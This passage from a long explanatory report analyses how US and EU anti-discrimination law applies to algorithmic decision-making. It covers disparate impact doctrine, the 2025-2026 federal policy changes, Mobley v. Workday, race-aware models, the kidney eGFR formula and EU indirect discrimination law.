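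At step two, the employer has to show that the practice measures something the job requires. Calibration is the fairness measure closest to this requirement. If scores predict performance equally well for both groups, the employer has good evidence. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a test may be unfair when one group scores lower without performing worse. The lender could point out that 80 per cent of its approved applicants repay in each group. But no statute requires equal predictive values, and a calibrated score could still fail if it predicts the wrong thing, such as supervisors' opinions.

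Step three compares two practices instead of two groups, so it does not correspond to any of the fairness measures. As a less discriminatory alternative, a plaintiff could offer the lender's second model, which is equally accurate and approves 560 people from A and 440 from B. Its approval rates are still unequal, and their ratio, 79 per cent, is still below four-fifths. Approving 500 people from each group would not qualify, because it would lead to more defaults. If no equally good alternative exists, the lender can lawfully keep its 20-point gap.

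None of the steps requires an employer to equalize error rates across groups (equalized odds), though a plaintiff could use unequal rates to argue that a model predicts badly for one group.

### How firmly each field rests on the law

The Constitution does not prohibit disparate impact. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the guarantee of equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. Disparate impact claims therefore depend on statutes and regulations, which support them more strongly in some fields than in others.

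| Field | Federal statute | Basis for disparate impact | Federal action in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | *Griggs* (1971) and the text of the 1991 Act | Justice Department opinion against broad liability |
| Housing and mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Supreme Court decision (2015) | Proposal to repeal the housing department's regulation |
| All credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Federal regulation (1977) and lower courts | New regulation denying liability |
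| Programmes with federal funds | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Agency regulations | Repeal of the Justice Department's regulation |

The retreat began on 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, which supports disparate impact claims. The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. That claim overstates the law as it stood, because workers have had to identify the cause of a gap since 1989 and employers have been able to defend a useful practice since *Griggs*.

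In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, reasoning that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. Private individuals had been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so only the agencies that provide the funds could enforce the rule. If a police force with Justice Department grants uses a risk score that flags far more Black people, the department will no longer treat the gap alone as a violation.

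### Credit without the "effects test"

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) replaced this with a statement that the Act does not provide for one. About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, most of them against it, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, but the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

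A lender can still violate the new rule with neutral features if it designs or uses them as proxies, intending to favour or disfavour a group. A bank would break the rule if it used distance from a branch to avoid Black borrowers, but not if its model happened to give distance a large weight.

The bureau relies on the statute's wording, which is its strongest argument. In 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of actions. Title VII bars practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The credit statute bars discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction but has no similar phrase. NCLC answers that the Senate report on the statute expressly relied on *Griggs*, and that Congress amended the law several times over 50 years without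 objecting to the effects test. This history is good evidence of Congress's intent, but today's Supreme Court usually gives more weight to the text.

The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the change increases the danger from lenders' algorithms, and it sued on 27 May 2026 to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the other plaintiffs are Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI. The last two help firms test their models for bias, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

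Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act over mortgages and other loans secured by a home. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, they must rely on state law, which is strong in states such as California, Massachusetts and New York and weaker elsewhere. The woman who scored 0.74 may therefore have a claim over a neutral model in one state but not in another. Lenders must still tell rejected applicants their reasons, a useful protection that the new rule did not change.

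### The Justice Department's constitutional argument

Title VII presents a harder problem for opponents of disparate impact, because Congress wrote the test into the statute. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to federal agencies, told the EEOC that the agency's long-standing reading of Title VII was unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out this argument:

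1. The government may not discriminate by race without a compelling justification, and it may not push private employers to do so either.
2. Almost every job requirement has an unequal effect on some protected group.
3. If unequal effects can make employers liable regardless of their intent, employers will protect themselves by making decisions based on race.
4. Liability for effects alone therefore makes the government responsible for race discrimination.

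The office argues that courts should read Title VII narrowly, using disparate impact only to "smoke out" practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. The phrase comes from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a dispute over a firefighters' promotion exam. The office does not conclude that courts must strike the statute down.

For a model of how to do this, the office turned to *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). That case concerned section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended to prohibit certain discriminatory results. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that section 2 creates liability only when the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The office thinks Title VII needs the same treatment, and proposes three limits that must all apply:

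- **Business necessity.** A practice need only be a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.
- **Causation.** Workers must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must allege facts supporting this when they first file the case.
- **Alternatives.** Workers must prove that another practice would cause less disparity and serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

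The causation limit would be especially hard on people rejected by software, since they rarely know an employer's selection rates or which features its model uses until a court orders the employer to disclose them. Even with the limit on alternatives, a worker could meet the test if the employer could retrain its model for $50 and get the same accuracy with a smaller gap. But the worker would have to find that model, and the employer could dispute whether it performs as well.

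### Replies to the opinion

The opinion is hard to reconcile with the text of the 1991 Act. Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, after the Supreme Court had tried to put that burden on workers. Presuming that tests and background checks are job-related returns most of the burden to workers. Congress also said it wanted to restore the concept of business necessity in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. The office's list of presumptively valid practices includes aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, which are close to the two practices the Court rejected in *Griggs*.

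*Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with a test of hidden intent, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no such intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that this finding was doubtful. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts make intent likely, but the Court did not rely on them. It held that a lack of discriminatory intent would not make the requirements lawful.

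*Callais* may not apply to hiring either. A state generally has to consider voters' race to draw a district where minority voters can elect their preferred candidate, but an employer can drop a useless test for everyone without considering any applicant's race. The office objects that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, but one of the two authorities it cites is Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case. If the objection were right, an employer might be barred from replacing an inaccurate test with an accurate one if its reason was that the first test excluded too many Black applicants.

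The argument about incentives is stronger. An employer with a ratio of 67 per cent may find it cheaper to hire by race than to defend its test in court, and the Uniform Guidelines make a defence expensive. They list 34 essential items of documentation for a statistical study of a test and 19 or 25 for other kinds of study. In the 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on statistics could lead to quotas. It responded by requiring proof of causation and giving defendants room to explain their policies, but it did not require evidence of intent. The government could also reduce the incentive to hire by race by simplifying the paperwork.

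A test of intent would miss most of the ways software comes to discriminate, such as a badly chosen label or a lack of data on one group. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes a version of this argument, pointing out that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. The *Griggs* approach makes such an employer find out whether its tool measures what the job requires, while the office's approach may make it safer for the employer not to check.

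### What the retreat leaves standing

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges, who stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. Title VII still contains the three-step test, *Griggs* remains binding precedent, and workers can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) therefore advises employers to continue analysing their workforce data and keep evidence that their selection methods work.

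The opinion also leaves age discrimination aside. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims by older workers in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), and the office accepts that such claims do not raise the same constitutional problem. Employers have an easier defence in age cases, because they only need to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

The Uniform Guidelines will probably not survive. They were never binding, because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, but courts have long treated them as the accepted way to prove that a test is job-related. In July 2026, the EEOC announced plans to rescind the guidelines' interpretive sections without inviting public comment, and projected that the change would take effect in January 2027. By October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360,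 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The guidelines remain in force until a final rule takes effect. A separate proposal, which does require public comment, would end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity.

Rescinding the guidelines would remove the EEOC's four-fifths rule but not employers' liability. Employers would also lose a safe harbour, according to the National Law Review, because the guidelines set out how to prove that a test was valid. Judges may well keep using the same principles. The commission has said its decision would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. In July 2026 it withdrew guidelines from 1979 that encouraged voluntary affirmative action, and it has also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records.

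### Mobley v. Workday

As federal agencies withdraw, private lawsuits matter more. The most prominent one about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed against a company whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none.

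The court first had to decide whether the plaintiff could sue a software vendor. Title VII applies mainly to employers, employment agencies and unions, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. In July 2024, the federal court in San Francisco held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly handed over to its software a traditional part of hiring, deciding which candidates to reject and which to advance. The court contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by the employer's own criteria. It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and allowed the disparate impact claims to continue.

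In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026, it ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" at a hearing because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

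These rulings establish only that a vendor can be a defendant if its product helps choose candidates, and other courts are free to disagree. They do not find that Workday's software discriminates. Employers can still be held liable too. If other courts follow this reasoning, vendors will have a reason to test their own products. A vendor is well placed to do so because it has the model and can see results from many employers, whereas a single employer may have too few applicants to detect a disparity.

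The age claim is probably the safest from the change in federal policy, because the Justice Department's opinion does not cover it. Mobley must still prove that a particular screening practice caused the disparity, which is difficult because each employer can configure the software differently.

### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law defined this to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. A bank, for example, would have had to assess its credit model for the risk of such discrimination even if no applicant had complained or sued.

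The legislature postponed this duty and then replaced it with duties of notice and review under SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. A person should be able to learn about an automated decision and have it reviewed. This helps an applicant whose file contains a mistake but, like explanations of single refusals, does much less for a group that a model scores too low. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply, but someone must find the pattern of low scores before using them.

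The federal government had objected to the 2024 law on different grounds, arguing in a December 2025 executive order that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This could happen in some cases. The lender's calibrated scores average 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. If the lender changed both averages to 0.5, the scores would overstate how many people in B will repay and understate how many in A will.

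But a firm can reduce a disparity without falsifying anything. The lender could use its second model, collect rent records, or look for a better label, as was done to narrow the racial gap in the hospital algorithm. It could also keep the scores and change who gets a loan, since a lending decision can be unwise or illegal but not false. The Colorado law required reasonable care rather than equal results, so it did not force firms to use methods that distort scores.

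### Consumer-protection law

The December 2025 order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC can also use the same body of law against biased software. It can act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. This test does not depend on a protected characteristic, so it could apply to a credit model that underrates everyone who has recently changed their phone number.

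In December 2023, the FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The agency alleged that false matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. It did not need to prove that Rite Aid intended to discriminate, because the company had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

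This route has limits. When the CFPB tried in 2022 to treat discrimination as an unfair practice throughout consumer finance, a federal court in Texas held that it had exceeded its powers. The FTC answers to an administration that has rejected disparate impact. But states have their own consumer-protection laws, and Massachusetts has used one against a lender's model. In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million to settle allegations, including that its model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

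## Should a system use race or sex to treat people more fairly?

A lender that never records race can still put Black applicants at a disadvantage by using the default rate at an applicant's college, the feature that Massachusetts objected to in Earnest's model. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every commonly used feature correlates at least partly with a protected characteristic, so a lender that dropped them all would have little left to predict with. Developers who want to reduce a disparity therefore usually need information about race or sex at some stage, and American law restricts how they may use it. Xiang (2022) warns that courts could permit biased algorithms while treating efforts to correct them as illegal discrimination.

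### Errors from ignoring sex or race

In Broward County, COMPAS calculated risk scores without regard to a defendant's sex. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so the scores overstated their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower. If a judge detained everyone who scored 7 or more, women with a 7 would go to jail while men with a 6, who were more likely to reoffend, went home. With scores that took sex into account, the county could detain fewer people for the same level of public safety.

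Ignoring group membership can also hurt a minority when the same feature predicts different outcomes in different groups. Suppose 1,000 of a lender's applicants have recently moved house. Of the 900 from group A, 450 would repay, and of the 100 from group B, 80 would. A model that ignores group gives all of them a score of 0.53, and with a threshold of 0.7 the lender refuses them all. If the model took group into account, the applicants from B would score 0.80 and get loans, while those from A would score 0.50 and still be refused.

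But greater accuracy does not always help the disadvantaged group. If B's movers repaid less often than A's, the same change would lower their scores. Someone who defends using race because it improves accuracy has to accept it in both cases or acknowledge having another goal.

### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin's version of COMPAS took sex into account. Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after seeing his high scores, argued that this use of sex violated his right to due process. The developer kept its method secret, so the two sides could not agree on how the tool used sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it assessed everyone the same way and then compared each offender with others of the same sex.

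In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that a tool that does not distinguish between men and women will misclassify both, so using sex improves accuracy, which benefits defendants and the justice system. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex, because the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record also supported the sentence. But the court held that a score cannot determine a sentence, and that any report containing one must include a warning to the judge about the tool's weaknesses, including studies that raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

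Loomis did not raise an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether there was a violation. Under that guarantee, a state that treats men and women differently must show that doing so substantially serves an important objective, and accurate sentencing might qualify. To treat people differently by race, the state must have a compelling objective and no workable way to achieve it without using race. Few policies survive this test, called strict scrutiny. Accuracy is not enough in employment either, and it did not justify the Los Angeles water department's practice of charging women more for their pensions.

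### Two ideas of equality

Chien and colleagues describe two principles behind these disputes. The anti-classification principle is that treating people differently because of a protected characteristic is discrimination, whichever group benefits. The anti-subordination principle is that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires considering a protected characteristic.

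Anti-classification and anti-subordination both forbid a bank from turning people away because they are Black. They conflict when a bank lowers its lending threshold for a group that past discrimination has left poorer. A supporter of anti-classification would say that every applicant deserves the same standard, and that institutions that sort people by race have a bad record. A supporter of anti-subordination would answer that applying one standard to people with unequal histories perpetuates the inequality. Sex-specific risk scores violate anti-classification, but refusing to use them keeps low-risk women in jail.

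The US Supreme Court has moved steadily towards anti-classification on race. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned promotion exams in the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates. Only the ten highest scorers were eligible for the eight vacancies, and all ten were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued the city.

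The Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. The city could have justified this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a gap in pass rates was not enough. But the Court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

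In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court found that their goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for judges to measure. It also found that the universities relied on racial stereotypes, set no end date, and disadvantaged some applicants by favoring others for a limited number of places. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives, if they give credit for a personal quality such as determination and not for race itself.

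The ruling applies directly to public bodies and to institutions that receive federal funds. A model that adds points for race would be hard to defend under its reasoning, because a fixed weight is more mechanical than anything Harvard did. Ho and Xiang had already warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that many fairness methods were incompatible with the admissions cases. They thought cases on government contracting offered a better defence, since these allow numerical remedies for an institution's own past discrimination. Part of that defence survives, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a government may consider race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law.

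### Four uses and their legal risks

Debates about "race-aware" algorithms often merge four practices that carry different risks under US law.

| Use of race or sex | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring disparities | Comparing approval rates in tests | Low |
| Training only | Shrinking a gap during training, then scoring people without knowing their group | Uncertain |
| Input to the score | Weighing a feature differently for each group | High for race, lower for sex in some fields |
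| Different thresholds | Approving A at 0.7 and B at 0.6 | Highest |

Measuring disparities is the safest use of race or sex because it does not decide anything about anyone. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court in Texas upheld the census's questions about race, reasoning that collecting information differs from using it. Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that developers can usually act on the disparities they find as well. They may drop supervisors' ratings that scored Black workers lower than equally productive white workers, or replace a bad label, as researchers did with the hospital algorithm. White workers may lose an advantage that came from biased data, but they had no right to it.

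Using race or sex only in training avoids sorting applicants openly, and many vendors of hiring software advertise this approach, but the system can still sort applicants through proxies. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley gave the example of a hiring model that must close a gap between men and women without knowing anyone's sex. It can do so by favouring long hair, which helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women. Kim thinks developers are safest when they can give a substantive reason for removing a feature, such as customer reviews that reflect racial stereotypes, and at greater risk when software removes features automatically until the gap disappears.

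Using race or sex as an input is riskier because it affects each person's score. Regulation B forbids lenders to do this. Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that a criminal risk tool could lawfully use race to decide which other facts count. For example, if unstable housing predicted reoffending less well for Black defendants, the tool could ignore it for them. Hellman compares this to police looking for a Black suspect because a witness described one. Courts have allowed that because the police are relying on the witness, not on a belief about Black people.

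The comparison is weak in one respect, because the claim that unstable housing means less for Black defendants is itself a generalisation about them, even if it helps them. Hellman also acknowledges that the Supreme Court has not ruled on the practices the argument relies on, and the Harvard decision came three years later.

Different thresholds for different races carry the most legal risk, and Hellman treats their illegality as uncontroversial. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex. Kim notes that a model that scores CVs might not count as a test, but still expects courts to object to anything that resembles a quota. Some of the statistically most effective methods are therefore legally risky. The separate cut-offs that Rodolfa and colleagues tested barely reduced accuracy, but a US agency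 that set them by race would probably lose in court.

### Is choosing a fairer model discrimination?

A lender might leave group membership out of its model but still choose that model because of its effect on groups. Suppose it has two equally accurate models and picks the second because the gap in approval rates between groups is smaller. Some people in group A who would have got a loan under the first model now do not get one.

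Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, asks whether an employer may use race in an algorithm to counteract a disparity the algorithm would otherwise produce. According to Kim, Bent answers that a fairness constraint based on race is probably disparate treatment, and that a court could establish its effect by removing the constraint and seeing whose result changes. The employer would then have to defend the constraint as voluntary affirmative action, which requires a manifest racial imbalance in a traditionally segregated type of job and a plan that does not unnecessarily harm other workers.

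Kim replies that there is no single correct model to compare with. A developer has to choose data, a label, features and a training method before considering race, and some of the results depend on chance. Removing one person from the training data can change the decision about another. A rejected loan applicant therefore cannot easily show that they would have succeeded if the developer had ignored race. The applicant also had no reason to rely on a model the lender never used, whereas New Haven's firefighters spent months studying for an exam the city had announced.

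The Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, would treat the lender's choice as intentional discrimination if the lender aimed to alter the racial balance. On this view, the lender's motive matters more than its method for the people who lose out. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group do not need extra evidence to prove disparate treatment, so a white applicant could sue on the same terms as a Black one.

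Kim's argument is strongest when developers consider race early, among many other design choices. It is weaker for the lender with two finished models, because the lender could list exactly who loses by its choice. But those people have no better claim to a loan than the people who replace them, because the models are equally accurate. The Office of Legal Counsel's position also has an internal difficulty, because the office accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can be evidence of intentional discrimination. If adopting the alternative were also discrimination, an employer could break the law either way.

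A school admissions case gives Kim's side some support. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's decision to replace its entrance exam with a process that reserved places for the best students at each middle school. Opponents said the school aimed to change its racial make-up. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which leaves other courts free to disagree. A developer can reduce the legal risk by choosing between models before using either, and by recording reasons for the choice that do not depend on racial proportions, such as a defective label.

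### The race term in the kidney formula

For two decades, American hospitals used race in estimating how well a patient's kidneys worked. The estimate starts from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood and healthy kidneys remove. In 1999, researchers found that Black patients in a study had better measured kidney function than other patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level. They suggested this was because Black people had more muscle on average, though the evidence was weak, and added a term for race to their formula. A version from 2009 multiplied every Black patient's result by about 1.16.

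Adjusting estimates of kidney function for race could delay a Black patient's transplant. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20, and those who have waited longer get priority. The same blood test result that gave a white patient an estimate of 18 would give a Black patient of the same age and sex an estimate of 20.9, so only the white patient's waiting time would begin. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* describes how such delays could make Black patients less likely to get a referral or a place on the list. Critics also objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to a person's muscle mass. In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force, which recommended a formula without race.

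Inker and colleagues published the replacement in 2021. It still uses age and sex. They compared the old and new formulas with direct measurements of kidney function and found these median errors:

| | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old formula, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| New formula, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Removing race therefore did not make the estimates more accurate. For Black patients, the typical error stayed the same size but changed direction, and for everyone else it grew. The difference between the groups' errors rose from 3.2 to 7.5. The case for the change depends on how the errors affect people. An estimate that is too high delays treatment, while one that is too low usually brings it forward, though it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or reject a willing kidney donor. Some patients who are not Black may now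 get a later diagnosis. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the formula without race more accurate and reduced the differences between groups.

The choice of formula also affects who counts as ill. Diao and colleagues estimated in 2020 that simply deleting the race term from the 2009 formula would raise the share of Black American adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 14.9 to 18.4 per cent. The actual increase should be smaller, because the replacement formula lowers Black patients' results by less than deleting the term would.

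The national transplant network banned formulas with a race term in July 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed, according to SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients. A hospital has to document that a candidate's result was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it. HealthDay reports that 21,119 candidates had gained waiting time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), compared with an average wait of three to five years.

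Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off, as one might expect from a one-off correction. UNOS (2024), the non-profit that has long run the network, found that Black candidates' chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list had risen by 3.2 percentage points. Transplants became more common overall in this period, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

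Many eligible patients received no extra time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom 109 received extra time. Another 104 received none because the hospital lacked the laboratory records to prove they qualified.

The correction itself takes race into account, since only Black candidates can qualify, so a strict supporter of anti-classification might object. But it is much easier to defend than a general preference because it helps only people whom a race-based formula demonstrably delayed, and gives them back only the time they lost.

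Courts have not yet decided whether the old formula was illegal. A federal judge in Georgia has allowed a Black veteran to sue UNOS under Title VI (Caulder, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, 2026). In February, another judge was considering whether a similar case against UNOS and the hospital Cedars-Sinai could proceed as a class action (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026). These cases could show whether a sincere belief that race improves accuracy is a defence.

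### Insurance pricing and positive action in Europe

The European Union has rejected that defence for sex in insurance. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same premiums, but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association challenged the provision allowing these exceptions. In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09), the Court of Justice struck it down in 2011, with effect from December 2012, because it had no time limit and so could have defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment indefinitely.

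Suppose a car insurer has equal numbers of young men and young women as customers, and expects yearly claims of €600 from each man and €400 from each woman. It used to be able to charge them different prices, but now it has to charge everyone €500, so the women pay €100 more than their claims cost. The same rule helps women who buy annuities, whom insurers used to pay less each month because they live longer. Guidance from the European Commission still lets insurers use real risk factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine.

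EU law allows positive action, meaning measures that compensate a disadvantaged group, but the Court of Justice has kept it narrow in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred women over better-qualified men.

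Hiring software with a lower threshold for women would probably fail for the same reason as the Swedish rule, if its score measures qualifications. Software that always broke ties in favour of women would resemble the rule in *Kalanke*. An employer could instead have the software flag ties for a manager, who would consider both candidates' circumstances. Since computed scores rarely tie exactly, the employer would also have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie.

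## What does European law prohibit?

Positive action is a narrow exception to a general ban on discrimination. EU law sets out that ban mainly in four directives from 2000 to 2006, which member states must write into their own law. The United Kingdom has left the EU but keeps similar rules in its Equality Act 2010. None of these laws has a separate test for software, so courts and equality bodies have applied the ordinary tests to credit scores, rider rankings and job advertising.

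### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

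Under European law, a lender discriminates directly if it takes 20 points off every woman's score, and may discriminate indirectly if it does the same to part-time workers, because more women than men work part-time. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, trace the idea of indirect discrimination to *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a German department store that restricted part-time workers' access to its pension scheme.

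Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires intent. This makes direct discrimination broader than disparate treatment in the United States, where using a neutral feature counts only if someone chose it to disadvantage a group. It is also harder to defend than indirect discrimination, because the directives allow a general justification only for the indirect form. For direct discrimination they list a few exceptions, such as genuine job requirements, some differences based on age, and positive action. The rules rest on the idea that a protected characteristic should not be a reason for worse treatment, even when the statistics behind it are accurate, and insurers lost the right to price by sex for this reason.

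A developer may still look at a protected characteristic. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) notes that UK law does not generally forbid a decision-maker from knowing or considering it. The legal test is whether the characteristic was the reason for the worse treatment.

### Justifying a disparity

In an indirect discrimination case, the claimant first presents evidence of a particular disadvantage, which may include statistics but does not have to. The defendant must then justify the practice in three steps:

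1. **Legitimate aim.** Avoiding loans that will default would qualify. Saving money would probably not be enough by itself.
2. **Suitability.** The practice must actually advance the aim, and do so consistently.
3. **Necessity.** No less discriminatory practice would achieve the aim as well. Even then, the harm to the people affected must not be out of proportion to the aim.

In *Kalliri* (2017), the Court of Justice applied these steps to a Greek rule that police recruits had to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The court accepted that having an effective police force was a legitimate aim. But it pointed out that many police tasks need little physical strength, that strength does not depend on height, and that Greece could test candidates' fitness instead. Height was a crude feature, as a university's name can be in a hiring model.

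American law has a similar structure but puts more of the burden of proof on the claimant. Under Title VII, a worker must identify an equally effective alternative to win at the last step, whereas in Europe the employer must show that there isn't one. This difference matters when the alternative is another version of a model that only the employer can retrain.

The final weighing of harms also has no clear American counterpart. Suppose the lender with groups A and B could halve its 20-point gap in approval rates by checking rent records, at €15 per application. In the United States, it could argue that this method is not equally effective because it is more expensive. In Europe, it could use the same argument to claim that its current method is necessary, but a court could still decide that €15 per application is small compared with the harm to group B.

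Some scholars doubt that this stricter test will make much difference to software. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) discusses legal scholar Philipp Hacker's argument that accurate prediction will often be a legitimate aim and an accurate model will usually outperform any human alternative. If so, most biased but accurate models would be legal.

Kelly-Lyth replies with the example of an employer whose model gives high scores to applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. High scorers do go on to get good reviews and quick promotions, but if managers favour men, the model accurately predicts only the managers' preferences. A court could therefore require the employer to explain why these features matter for the job. Kelly-Lyth concedes that existing case law may not require such an explanation, so the argument is about how judges should develop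 the test.

### When does a proxy count as direct discrimination?

Accuracy can justify indirect discrimination but not direct discrimination, so whether an accurate model is lawful can depend on how a court classifies a proxy. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination, whereas most scholars had assumed that such bias was indirect.

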